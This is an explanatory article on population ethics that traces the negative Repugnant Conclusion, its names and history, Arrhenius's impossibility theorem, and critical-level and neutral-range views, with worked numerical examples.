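# Negative Mere Addition and the Negative Repugnant Conclusion

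## What the negative Repugnant Conclusion says and where its names come from

The negative Repugnant Conclusion is a claim in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. According to this claim, for any population of people who live in agony, there is a much larger population that is worse, even though every life in it is only slightly bad. The claim follows by simple arithmetic from the most familiar way of ranking populations, but most people find it hard to believe, and the known ways of avoiding it have serious drawbacks.

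The negative Repugnant Conclusion is the counterpart of a better-known claim about good lives, the Repugnant Conclusion, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Both claims depend on the same few concepts.

### Welfare, zero and the total view

Lifetime welfare is how well a whole life goes for the person living it. Philosophers in this debate usually write it as a number, with a zero level that divides lives worth living (above zero) from lives not worth living (below). Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, simply assumes that such a level exists. John Broome defines it by starting with well-being at each moment, as Cullity (2005) explains in a review of Broome's book *Weighing Lives*. A constant level of well-being counts as zero if continuing to live at it would be neither better nor worse for you than ceasing to live, and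 a life spent entirely at that level has a lifetime welfare of zero.

Parfit's examples of lives barely worth living were animals with enough slight pleasures to tip the balance, such as cows munching grass or lizards basking in the sun. For lives that fall just short of being worth living, Mogensen considers young fish. A cod may leave a million fry, almost none of which survive to breed. A very short life that ends in a painful death may well not be worth living, but if the creature is barely conscious, the life may fall only slightly short. A human life of this kind is harder to picture, but one could take the drab existence of "muzak and potatoes" that Parfit described and add just enough discomfort to make it not worth living.

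A bad life here is any life below zero, from one just below it to a lifetime of torture. A population axiology is a theory that ranks populations of different sizes as better or worse. It does not by itself imply what anyone should do, so a person could accept that one population is worse than another and still deny that anybody has a duty to prevent it. The rankings assume that other things are equal, meaning that the two outcomes differ only in who exists and how well they live, not in such things as broken promises or violated rights.

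The simplest axiology is the total view, which Nebel (2022) calls totalism in *Totalism without Repugnance*. On this view, one population is better than another if and only if its sum of lifetime welfare is higher.

### Parfit's conclusion and mere addition

Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, one can imagine a far larger population that would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. The total view implies this because it ranks populations by the sum of their welfare. Ten lives at 100 sum to 1,000, while 1,001 lives at 1 sum to 1,001. Parfit compared the larger population to a vast heap of milk bottles that each hold one drop, which may contain more milk than a few full bottles.

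The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick came near the idea before him. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick wrote that population ought to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum. Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995), in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations*, credit Sidgwick with noting the implication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* is more cautious and describes him as "close to acknowledging" it. The caution seems right, because Sidgwick gives the rule that generates the conclusion but does not go on to describe a world of lives barely worth living and ask whether it could really be the better one.

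If only the total view led to the Repugnant Conclusion, the obvious remedy would be to drop the total view. Parfit's mere addition paradox is the reason this does not work so easily. Mere addition means adding people whose lives are worth living without making anyone else worse off. Nebel (2019), in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, gives a version with numbers:

- In population A, ten billion people live at 100.
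- In A+, the same ten billion live at 111, and a further 9.99 trillion people, in some distant corner of the universe, live at 1.
- In Z, all of these people live at 2.

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the only other change is the addition of lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people exist in both, the total rises from 11.1 trillion to 20 trillion, and Z is more equal. If "better than" is transitive, these two comparisons imply that Z is better than A. The argument does not assume the total view. Parfit's own version has a weaker first premise, since the original people gain nothing and the premise is only that adding worthwhile lives does not make things worse.

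The argument circulated well before *Reasons and Persons*. According to Nebel, Parfit had shared a draft called "Overpopulation" as early as 1973. Peter Singer discussed it in print in 1976, and Thomas Schwartz published a version in 1979, three years before Parfit published his own.

### The mirror image

The negative version concerns lives that are not worth living. In *The Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, the philosopher Tim Mulgan (2002) asks the reader to imagine a world, A-minus, "where ten billion people have lives of excruciating agony". On the total view there is a worse world, Z-minus, in which a vast number of people have lives that are almost worth living. The total view ranks Z-minus as worse because it has so many more people, even though none of them suffers nearly as much as everyone in A-minus does.

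The sums match those for good lives, with a minus sign in front:

| Population | Number of lives | Welfare of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent lives | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lives barely worth living | 1,001 | 1 | 1,001 |
| Agonising lives | 10 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Slightly bad lives | 1,001 | −1 | −1,001 |

Since −1,001 is lower than −1,000, the 1,001 slightly bad lives are the worse population.

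The argument does not depend on these particular figures. Suppose there are *m* agonising lives at −*a* and *n* slightly bad lives at −*b*. The slightly bad population has the lower sum when *n* is greater than *ma*/*b*. For Mulgan's ten billion people at −100, a trillion and one lives at −1 are enough. If the slightly bad lives are at −0.001, the number required rises to a quadrillion and one. Nebel traces the fact that some number is always enough to the Archimedean property of the real numbers: however small one positive number is and however large another, enough copies of the small one add up to more than the large one. So the total view yields the conclusion when a single real number measures the welfare of each life. Nebel proposes giving up that assumption and keeping the rest of the total view.

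An axiology that does not add up welfare can avoid the negative Repugnant Conclusion. The average view ranks populations by their average welfare, so it implies that ten lives at −100 are worse than any number of lives at −1. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it also implies that a population of one person in constant torture is worse than a population of millions whose torment is only slightly less severe. For example, it ranks one person at −100 below a million people at −99. Many would call this at least as bad as the conclusion the average view avoids.

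Rejecting the conclusion most naturally means holding that some number of agonising lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen distinguishes this stronger claim from a weaker position, on which ten billion lives of agony are never *better* than a vast population of slightly bad lives but need not be worse either, because the two might not be comparable. He expects most people who reject the conclusion to find the weaker position too weak. He is probably right about the intuition. Few people would say that neither is worse if asked to compare billions of people in lifelong agony with any number of people whose lives fall just short of being worth living.

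Mulgan judges the negative Repugnant Conclusion at least as repugnant as Parfit's original, and he uses it against philosophers who defend the total view by raising the standard for a life worth living. Nebel reports that many people find it no less repugnant than the original. But according to Mogensen, the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson wrote in 2005 that they could not see what was repugnant about it. Someone who thinks that every bad life makes things worse, by an amount that doesn't shrink as more such lives are added, will regard the conclusion as a surprising fact about very large numbers.

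### Who named what

Mulgan uses the name "Reverse Repugnant Conclusion" in his title, and Mogensen credits the phrase to both Mulgan and the Swedish philosopher Erik Carlson. In *Mere Addition and Two Trilemmas of Population Ethics*, Carlson (1998) presents two sets of three unappealing options. One comes from Parfit's mere addition paradox, and Carlson describes the other as "a kind of mirror image" of it that had apparently gone unnoticed.

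Also in 1998, Blackorby, Bossert, Donaldson and the economist Marc Fleurbaey published an article that Nebel lists under the title "Critical Levels and the (Reverse) Repugnant Conclusion". It had already circulated as a discussion paper in 1997. The title does not make clear what "reverse" means, and a nearly identical phrase had by then appeared with a different meaning. The best evidence is that Nebel, when he states the negative conclusion in 2022, cites this article together with Carlson's. This suggests that the four economists also meant the mirror image, and that the phrase was in use with that meaning by 1997. Mulgan gave the conclusion the wording that later writers quote, but he did not coin the phrase, and Carlson may not have either.

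The other common name, "negative repugnant conclusion", appears in Cullity's review of Broome's 2004 book *Weighing Lives*. Cullity puts the phrase in quotation marks while listing difficulties that Broome raises for his own theory, so it is very likely Broome's. The claim, as Cullity states it, differs slightly from Mulgan's. The members of the huge population live just below what Broome calls the neutral level for adding a life, at which one more person makes the world neither better nor worse. Other writers call this the critical level. If it coincides with the zero level, Broome's claim and Mulgan's are the same. If it is higher, the people in the huge population may have lives that are worth living, and it is even harder to accept that they are worse off as a group than people "suffering atrociously". Nebel uses Broome's name for Mulgan's claim, since the many people in his version have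 lives that are "very nearly worth living".

The "Reversed Repugnant Conclusion" in Arrhenius and Bykvist (1995) is a different claim from the "Reverse Repugnant Conclusion" and involves no bad lives. The claim is that, compared with a population of at least five billion people who all have a good quality of life, some very much smaller population would be better even though its members are only slightly better off. In the extreme case, a single person would be better than any number of people who live almost as well. This reverses the roles of size and quality in Parfit's conclusion, where a huge number of people makes up for poor lives, by letting a small improvement in quality make up for the absence of nearly everybody.

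Arrhenius and Bykvist arrive at the reversed conclusion by asking whether counting average welfare as well as the total would avoid Parfit's conclusion. Suppose the value of a population is twice its average welfare plus its total welfare. Two people who each live at *q* then have a value of 4*q* (2*q* from the average and 2*q* from the total). Six people at half that level also have a value of 4*q*, so larger numbers can still make up for lower quality. But so does one person at four-thirds of *q*, which means higher quality can also make up for smaller numbers. Any fixed positive weights produce both effects, so the mixture still implies Parfit's conclusion and adds the reversed one. The average view on its own implies the reversed conclusion in its starkest form, yet on that view the *negative* Repugnant Conclusion is false, so the two names should be kept distinct.

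The negative mere addition principle, as Mogensen calls it, connects bad lives to the negative conclusion. According to this principle, adding one life below the zero level to any population, with no effect on anyone else, makes the outcome worse. In his notation, the principle is *X* ≻ *X* + [*L*], where *X* is any population, [*L*] is a single life at a negative welfare level and ≻ means "is better than". He calls it extremely plausible and cites no earlier source for it, but he does not present it as a discovery. The idea is older than his paper. One of the theories that Arrhenius and Bykvist examined in 1995 gives no value to good lives below a certain quality, while negative welfare "always has negative value" and counts in full. On that theory, every added bad life lowers the value of the population.

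Mogensen's Negative Mere Addition principle is stronger than its name suggests. Parfit needed only the premise that adding good lives does not make things worse, and the exact mirror of that premise would be that adding bad lives does not make things better. Mogensen's principle implies that each added bad life makes things worse. This stronger claim is easy to accept, because very few people doubt that adding someone whose life is not worth living makes the world worse, though many doubt that adding someone with a pleasant life always improves it. The total view satisfies the principle, since a life at −1 always lowers the total by 1. The average view violates it, since adding a person at −90 to a world whose only inhabitant is at −100 raises the average to −95.

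## How adding bad lives leads to the conclusion, and what Arrhenius proved

Arrhenius (2000) stated the negative mere addition principle under that name in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, more than twenty years before Mogensen, and called it "uncontroversial". The principle also fits common opinion about having children. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2026) write in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* that most people say it could be wrong to create someone who would be utterly miserable.

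The corresponding principle about good lives has weaker support, and Parfit had doubts about it. In a referee report that Arrhenius quotes, Parfit wrote that if the added people have lives only just worth living, most people "find it easy to believe" that the outcome is worse. Anyone who agrees can reject the first step of Parfit's paradox. Rejecting the same step in a mirrored paradox would mean saying that adding people whose lives are not worth living makes the world no worse.

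### Theories that break the principle, and one that keeps it

The average view can break the principle by a wide margin. If 990 people at −1 join ten people at −100, the average rises from −100 to −1.99, although nobody is better off. Parfit made this point with a case called Hell Three, in which sadistic tyrants give most people lives much worse than nothing. The tyrants truthfully promise these people that any children they have will suffer slightly less than their parents. The average view implies that these people ought to have children.

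The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a compromise between the average and total views, which he called theory X′. It multiplies average welfare by a number that grows more slowly as the population increases. The first person adds 1 to this number, the second adds *k*, the third adds *k*² and so on, where *k* is a fraction between 0 and 1. Suppose that *k* is 0.9 and the only person alive has a welfare of −100, so that the population has a value of −100. If a second person is added with a welfare of −1, the average becomes −50.5 and the multiplier 1.9, for a value of about −96, so the theory counts adding this bad life as an improvement. Arrhenius proves that this can happen for every choice of *k*.

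The philosopher Theodore Sider's principle GV is more instructive, because it keeps the negative mere addition principle and still avoids the negative Repugnant Conclusion. GV counts the worst of the bad lives in full, the next worst at *k* times its welfare, the next at *k*² times, and so on. It treats good lives separately, starting from the best. If *k* is 0.9, any number of lives at −1 have a combined value above −10, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … never reaches 10, while a single life at −100 has a value of −100. So every added bad life makes things worse, but no number of slightly bad lives is as bad as one life of agony.

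The negative mere addition principle does not imply the negative Repugnant Conclusion by itself. The argument also needs a premise that stops the badness of extra lives from shrinking towards zero. Such shrinking is hard to defend. Arrhenius credits Krister Bykvist with the example of a world crowded with people who all live in the same hell. Suppose we add two people, one in that same hell and one whose life is barely worth living. Under GV, the new hellish life counts for almost nothing because so many others are like it, while the new good life counts in full because it is the only one. So GV ranks adding both people as an improvement. Sider did not advocate GV himself, because of what it implies about inequality. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, argue that views of this kind, combined with plausible assumptions about the size and welfare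 of the world's population over time, have implications that should trouble anyone who rejects the total view for its repugnance.

### The mirrored paradox

One way to look for the missing premise is to reverse the signs in Parfit's mere addition paradox, as the reconstruction below does.

| Population | Lives | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agony | 10 at −100 | −1,000 | −100 |
| Enlarged | the same 10 at −100, and 990 more at −1 | −1,990 | −1.99 |
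| Levelled | all 1,000 at −2 | −2,000 | −2 |

The negative mere addition principle implies that Enlarged is worse than Agony. If Levelled is worse than Enlarged, and "worse than" is transitive, then Levelled is worse than Agony. A thousand slightly bad lives would then be worse than ten lives of agony.

The argument is weakest at the comparison between Levelled and Enlarged. In Parfit's original, concern for equality and concern for the total both favour the corresponding step. Arrhenius (2000) remarks in *Future Generations* that, in a similar case, ranking the equal future below the unequal one looks like "an untenable anti-egalitarianism". In the mirrored version the two concerns conflict. Levelling raises each of the ten worst-off people, who are in agony, by 98 points and lowers each of the other 990 by one point. The total falls by 10, so Levelled is worse on the total view. But an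 egalitarian would say that Levelled is better, since the ten escape their agony and everyone ends up equal.

So the mirrored paradox also needs the premise that enough small losses outweigh relieving a few people of agony. Someone who rejects the negative Repugnant Conclusion will probably reject this premise too, for much the same reason.

We can test the premise by breaking the move to equality into small exchanges. If the enlarged population had 98 million people at −1 instead of 990, we could raise the ten people in agony from −100 to −99 in exchange for lowering one million of the others from −1 to −2. Even someone who gives the worst off a good deal of priority might think that this makes things worse. After 98 such exchanges, with a different million each time, everybody is at −2. Anyone who thinks that this final result is better than the enlarged population has to say that, in at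 least one exchange, one point each for ten people mattered more than one point each for a million. That takes more than a mild preference for equality, though it isn't absurd.

Carlson's second trilemma, the "mirror image" he announced in 1998, concerns the same subject. He credits Ng with the first explicit statement of the original trilemma, and Arrhenius sets out a result of Ng's that has this form: no theory can accept mere addition, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and always prefer a perfectly equal population to an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare. Carlson's abstract does not list the three options of the second trilemma. But the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2024), in an essay on the state of population ethics, cites Carlson's paper for the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, so accepting that conclusion is very probably one of them.

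### A sequence of small steps

The second argument for the conclusion avoids the conflict over equality, because everyone in each population is equally badly off. It also starts with ten lives at −100. The next population has a hundred lives at −99, the one after that has a thousand at −98, and so on, with each population ten times larger than the last and its members one point less badly off. After 99 steps there are 10¹⁰⁰ lives at −1. If each population is worse than the one before it, then by transitivity the last is worse than the first.

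Each step in the sequence is plausible even to someone who has never heard of the total view, which is its advantage over simply adding up welfare. Few people would deny that a hundred lives of agony are worse than ten lives of very slightly greater agony. The argument works as long as, for any number of bad lives, *some* larger number of slightly less bad lives would be worse. The larger number doesn't have to be exactly ten times the smaller one.

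This premise is the negative counterpart of Arrhenius's Quantity condition, under which enough extra people can make up for a slight fall in welfare among good lives. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), the philosopher Teruji Thomas shows how applying Quantity repeatedly leads from excellent lives to lives barely worth living. With the signs of the welfare levels reversed, the same reasoning leads from agony to lives that are only slightly bad.

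Anyone who wants to resist the argument and keep transitivity has to reject at least one of its 99 steps. The average view rejects all of them, because the average rises every time. Principle GV, with *k* at 0.9, rejects the second, because a hundred lives at −99 have a value of about −990, while a thousand at −98 have a higher value of about −980. The remaining option is to hold that agonising lives are what the philosopher Calvin Baker calls "weakly inferior" to slightly bad ones, meaning that some number of agonising lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If so, the sequence must contain two neighbouring levels, one point apart, at which some number of the worse lives is at least as bad as any number of the better ones. Philosophers call this break a lexical threshold.

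### Arrhenius's theorem

The arguments so far concern whether a few plausible premises lead to one unwelcome conclusion. Arrhenius asks more broadly whether any population axiology can satisfy a short list of minimal conditions, and he has proved in a series of theorems that none can.

The early theorems include a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion, and some philosophers answered that we should accept that conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore replaced the ban with one on the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to give up. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives and a great many lives barely worth living. The total view implies this. Ten lives at 100 sum to 1,000, but ten lives at −100 and 2,001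 lives at 1 sum to 1,001. Arrhenius notes that a person could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

The theorem states that no population axiology satisfies all of the following five conditions:

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
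- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person, at any level of welfare, is acceptable if enough other people have excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of lives, at some negative level, that would be at least as bad to add as any number of lives worth living.
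- Weak Quality Addition: whoever else exists, there is some population of excellent lives that would be at least as good to add as some number of terrible lives plus any number of lives barely worth living.

Weak Quality Addition is a slightly stronger version of the ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because it allows for bystanders. Both it and Weak Non-Sadism explicitly mention bad lives. General Non-Extreme Priority also covers them, because the person who loses may already be in agony. Egalitarian Dominance and Non-Elitism apply at every welfare level, but the proof uses them only to compare good lives.

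None of the five conditions rules out the negative Repugnant Conclusion, and neither does any condition in Arrhenius's other theorems. Thomas lists the conditions of all six theorems in the series, and each theorem has a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion, the Very Repugnant Conclusion or a variant of one of these with bystanders. Arrhenius has therefore not proved that the negative conclusion is unavoidable. Accepting it also does not help anyone satisfy all the conditions of one of his theorems, since none of those conditions requires rejecting it.

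The proof is still relevant, because it uses the same technique of small steps. In Thomas's shorter version it runs roughly as follows:

1. Begin with a group of people who have excellent lives, and a group of bystanders whose lives are barely worth living.
2. By repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority, it would be at least as good if some of the bystanders sank into torment and the rest had excellent lives.
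3. By Weak Non-Sadism, it would be at least as good again if any number of people with lives barely worth living existed in place of the tormented people.
4. By repeated use of Non-Elitism, if there are enough of these newcomers, it would be at least as good if everyone lived at the same very low positive level.
5. By Egalitarian Dominance, it would be better still if everyone lived at a slightly higher level that is also very low.

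The final population is better than the first, even though none of the excellent lives remain. This is the Repugnant Conclusion with bystanders. Applying General Non-Extreme Priority once more puts some people in torment in exchange for excellent lives for others, which contradicts the ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's version of that last round. Weak Quality Addition allows the number of terrible lives, and how bad they are, to vary with the bystanders. But the proof needs extra bystanders with excellent lives, and their number depends on the number and badness of the terrible lives. The repaired theorem requires a slightly stronger ban, in which the same number and badness of terrible lives work for every group of bystanders. Thomas thinks violating this ban is not much less repugnant than violating the original, and the repaired theorem does seem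 to keep almost all of its force.

Denying transitivity would block both this proof and the sequence of small steps. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested something along these lines. Arrhenius replies that the problem returns when we ask what people ought to choose. The result is then situations in which every available action is wrong, rather than a contradictory ranking. A later chapter, *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, sets out how to prove the theorems about "better than" without assuming transitivity.

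### Does the theorem beg the question against suffering?

Knutsson rejects the theorem because of General Non-Extreme Priority, which allows gains for people whose lives are already worth living to make up for someone else's misery. Each use of the condition makes a miserable person only slightly worse off, but with repeated use, as in the second step of the proof, people can fall all the way into torment as long as enough others have excellent lives. Knutsson finds this "extremely implausible". He holds that happiness can never compensate for another person's suffering, and even that positive welfare does not exist, so the theorem poses no problem for him.

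He is right about where the assumption enters. In *Précis Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2017) wrote that "everyone seems to agree" on his conditions, but his examples were that it is better if everyone is better off, and better to create good lives than bad ones. General Non-Extreme Priority is much more contentious. Knutsson rejects it himself and names the philosophers Clark Wolf, Christoph Fehige and David Benatar as likely to reject it too.

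However, in his 2000 paper, Arrhenius defended a weaker version of the condition on the ground that, without it, a slight gain for one person can outweigh a large loss for any number of others. Suppose that one miserable person could avoid one more second of a mild headache, but only if a billion people had lives barely worth living instead of excellent ones. Someone who rejects every exchange of this kind must say that sparing the one person is better. How bad that sounds depends on what the billion lives are like. If a life barely worth living contains a lot of pain that its pleasures only just outweigh, the billion people would also suffer more than they would in excellent lives, and a view on which only suffering matters might favor sparing them instead. The case is harder for Knutsson if their lives contain no pain either way. He thinks the difference between such lives matters little,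 and many people will disagree.

Knutsson's objection does not apply to the negative Repugnant Conclusion, which involves no happiness. He treats the weighing of bad things against each other as a separate and less important question. He calls the view that enough of any bad thing can outweigh any other "pretty defensible", though he does not hold it.

### How fine-grained is welfare?

The word "slightly" relies on another of the theorem's assumptions, that there is a finite series of welfare levels from terrible lives to excellent ones, with only a small difference between each level and the next. Thomas suggests a difference about as large as the benefit of eating one gram of chocolate. Much of the appeal of General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism depends on these differences being small. If neighbouring levels were far apart in value, some losses from one level to the next could plausibly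 be too grave for any number of smaller gains to outweigh.

Arrhenius thinks that such a series must exist. He argues that either there are only finitely many levels between any two lives, or there is always another level in between, in which case we can choose a series with steps as small as we like. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, shows that this reasoning fails. Suppose that a pair of numbers measures each life, and that the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal, just as the second letters of two words affect their alphabetical order only when the first letters are the same. Then (2, 1) is higher than (1, 1), and even higher than (1, 1,000,000). If only changes in the second number count as slight, no finite series of slight improvements leads from (1, 1) to (2, 1). Carlson argues that if welfare has this structure, some population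 axiologies satisfy all five conditions, and he extends the objection to Arrhenius's other theorems about better and worse populations.

The sequence from agony to slightly bad lives depends on the same assumption, so Carlson's dictionary ordering would block it too. If agony differs from mild misery in the first number, 99 small steps will never connect them, and adding more small steps won't help. This is a gap in the argument, but it is hard to believe that pain works this way. A life of torture could become a life of mild discomfort through a long but finite series of changes, each removing one second of pain or dulling it by a barely noticeable amount. On the dictionary ordering, at least one of those changes would have to make an enormous difference to how well the life goes.

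## Moving the line between good and bad lives

Both Parfit's conclusion and its negative counterpart depend on where the zero level lies, and some defenders of the total view think Parfit put it too low. If lives barely worth living are much better than muzak and potatoes, a vast world full of them may not be so repugnant. According to Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), Jesper Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö suggest that even privileged people in prosperous societies typically have lives only barely worth living.

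Mulgan objects that lives just above zero and lives just below it are nearly alike, so anything that makes the first sound better does the same for the second. Suppose that zero lies just under the life of a typical office worker in a rich country. Parfit's huge population then consists of office workers, which makes his Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept. But the huge population in the negative conclusion consists of people who live almost as well, perhaps with slightly more back pain. The total view implies that enough of these people would be worse than ten billion people in excruciating agony. Lowering the zero level makes this easier to accept, but it also makes lives just above zero worse, so the original Repugnant Conclusion becomes harder to accept again.

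Because Ryberg and Tännsjö are making a claim about where zero really is, not choosing a convenient place for it, they can reply that the people with slightly worse backs have lives not worth living, whatever those people think. This reply is consistent but awkward, because we must trust our sense that such lives are pleasant enough when we consider Parfit's conclusion and distrust it when we consider the negative one. So Mulgan does defeat the attempt to make the total view palatable just by describing marginal lives more generously. He does not show that the total view is false, and his argument does not affect a defender who has some independent reason to distrust intuitions about huge populations.

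Thornley, in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, gives the problem a more general form. He imagines two lives that are identical except that the second has one less gumdrop's worth of pleasure and one more hangnail's worth of pain. If the line between good and bad lives falls between these two, then enough lives of the first kind are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the second kind are worse than any population of awful ones. Thornley calls this Maximal Repugnance and thinks that at least one half of it will be implausible wherever the line falls. Any reader who finds a middling life at which both halves seem merely odd would still need a reason to think that the line falls there.

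### Subtracting a fixed amount from every life

Critical-level views leave the zero level alone and draw a second line. In 1984, Blackorby and Donaldson proposed subtracting a fixed critical level *c* from everyone's welfare before adding up, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) recount in *The structure of critical sets*. The value of a population whose members have welfare *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ is then

(*u*₁ − *c*) + (*u*₂ − *c*) + … + (*u*ₙ − *c*).

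If *c* is 0, this is the total view. If *c* is 10, a life at 1 counts as −9, so no number of lives barely worth living can be better than a population of excellent ones.

This view gives negative value to lives between 0 and 10, even though they are worth living. A life at 9 counts as −1, so 1,101 such lives count as −1,101. Ten lives at −100 count as −110 each, or −1,100 together. The view therefore ranks a world of 1,101 people with lives worth living below a world of ten people in agony.

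Philosophers call this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion. In Huemer's formulation, it can be better to add some unhappy people to the world than to add a larger number of happy ones. With *c* at 10, for example, adding one person at −100 lowers the value by 110, while adding 111 people at 9 lowers it by 111. Huemer reserves the name Strong Sadistic Conclusion for the claim that any world of tormented people is better than some world of people whose lives are barely worth living. Thornley calls a similar claim about whole populations simply the Sadistic Conclusion.

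A positive critical level also makes the *negative* Repugnant Conclusion easier to reach. A life at −1 now counts as −11, so 101 such lives are worse than the ten lives of agony, compared with 1,001 on the total view. Avoiding the conclusion for lives at −1 requires a negative critical level. If *c* is −10, a life at −1 counts as +9, and no number of these lives can be worse than the ten lives of agony. But then adding one of these bad lives improves the world, contrary to the negative mere addition principle, and 123 of them (worth 1,107) are better than ten excellent lives at 100 (worth 1,100). The negative Repugnant Conclusion also still holds for lives below −10, since 901 lives at −11 are worse than the ten lives of agony.

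Mulgan considers combining a positive critical level with an unusually low zero level, so that lives just below zero are plainly wretched. He objects that this leaves "an implausibly broad zone of indifference". On the formula above, each life between the two levels makes the world worse, rather than being a matter of indifference.

Broome gives two reasons for a positive critical level besides avoiding Parfit's conclusion. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, rejects both. The first is that a life at zero throughout may be as bad as a life spent in a coma, so it would plausibly be better if such a life never started. Bykvist replies that a life at zero need not be empty, because it could contain worthwhile activities whose pleasures and pains exactly balance at each moment.

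The other reason is that we value longevity. One person who lives for four periods at a welfare of 1 contributes 4 − *c*, while two people who each live for two periods at that welfare contribute 4 − 2*c* between them, so a positive *c* favours the single longer life. Broome's example is a couple who can either extend their child's life or have a new baby. Bykvist thinks our reaction to this case reflects the loss to a child who already exists and the duties of parents, neither of which has much to do with how the formula divides time between lives. *c* would have to be very high for saving the existing child to be better even when the new baby would have a blissful life. It could then be better to create some miserable lives than a huge number of nearly blissful ones. Bykvist advises Broome to set the critical level at zero and accept Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. This avoids the Sadistic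 Conclusion but implies the negative Repugnant Conclusion, which Bykvist does not discuss.

### Broome's neutral range

Broome would like to replace the single line with a wide band. Most of us think that adding a person is neither good nor bad across a range of welfare levels, and such a range might soften both conclusions. But additions within the range cannot all leave the world *equally* good, as an example in Cullity's review shows. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10, and three people live at 10. If adding a fourth person at 10 and adding the same person at 1 both left the world as good as before, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good, but the first is clearly better.

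Broome therefore treats the neutral level as vague. We calculate the value of each population at every level in the range. One population is better than another if it has the higher value at all of them. If the ranking differs between levels, we cannot say that either is better.

With a range from 0 to 10, the 1,101 people at 9 are no longer definitely worse than the ten people in agony, because they come out far ahead when the neutral level is 0. This makes the Sadistic Conclusion somewhat less troubling. But the 1,001 lives at −1 still come out worse than the ten lives of agony at every level from 0 to 10. Softening Mulgan's version of the negative conclusion requires a range that extends below zero, say from −10 to 10, and then we can no longer say that adding a life at −1 makes things worse. Broome's compromise can therefore avoid ranking many slightly bad lives below a few lives of agony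 only by giving up part of the negative mere addition principle.

Another problem is what Broome calls greedy neutrality. Cullity illustrates it with two populations, using a range from 0 to 10. In the first, four people live at 10, 10, 5 and 5. In the second, the third person is at 1 and the fourth never exists.

| Neutral level | (10, 10, 5, 5) | (10, 10, 1, –) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 + 10 + 5 + 5 = 30 | 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 |
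| 10 | 0 + 0 − 5 − 5 = −10 | 0 + 0 − 9 = −9 |

The second population seems clearly worse. It is worse for the third person and better for nobody, and it has a lower total and a lower average. Yet it is better if the neutral level is 10, so on Broome's theory we cannot say that it is worse. Moving from the second population to the first benefits one person and makes a supposedly neutral addition, but that addition prevents us from saying that the change as a whole is an improvement.

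A narrower range would handle this case correctly, since the first population comes out better at any level below 9. But Cullity points out that a similar counterexample can be built for any range, however narrow. He also argues that the problem does not come from adding up welfare. The populations F = (10, 1, –), G = (1, –, 10) and H = (–, 10, 1), where each position stands for a particular person, illustrate his point. Only the first person exists in both F and G, and that person is better off in F. If the other lives are neutral, F is better than G. By the same reasoning, G is better than H and H is better than F, so the ranking is circular.

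Broome accepts that any compromise will be somewhat counterintuitive, and he looks for the least implausible width. According to Harvard's lecture report, *John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, greedy neutrality could swallow up our assessments of any environmental or social policy that changes how many people will live. Broome suggested in the lecture that this probably gives us reason to reject the intuition of neutrality.

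### Gustafsson's range between good and bad

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson also uses a range, but he changes what it means for a life to be good or bad. On his view, as Thornley describes it, lives in the range are neither good nor bad *for the people who live them*, so there is a wide gap between the worst good life and the best bad one. Adding a life in this range makes a population neither better, nor worse, nor equally good.

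Suppose the gap runs from −10 to 10. A life at 9 falls just short of being good, but no number of such lives is worse than ten lives at −100. So Gustafsson avoids the conclusion in Mulgan's wording, which concerns lives almost worth living. He also keeps the negative mere addition principle, because only lives below −10 now count as bad, and adding any such life makes things worse. He still faces a version of the conclusion about lives just below the gap, since enough lives at −11 are worse than the ten lives of agony. But a life at −11 is far from good, which makes that ranking easier to believe.

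Gustafsson accepts greedy neutrality, but Thornley argues that it is worse than it looks. Suppose that a "blank" life, which contains only a minute of dreamless sleep, falls at 0, inside the gap. Ten excellent lives at 100 are better than ten lives of agony at −100. But if we add 201 blank lives to the excellent ones, their combined value at the top of the range is 900 − 2,010 = −1,110, which is below the −1,100 for the lives of agony. The combined population is therefore no longer better than the lives of agony, even though nobody in it suffers. Moving the gap away from blank lives doesn't help, because some other very simple life, with a little pleasure and no pain or a little pain and no pleasure, will then have the same effect.

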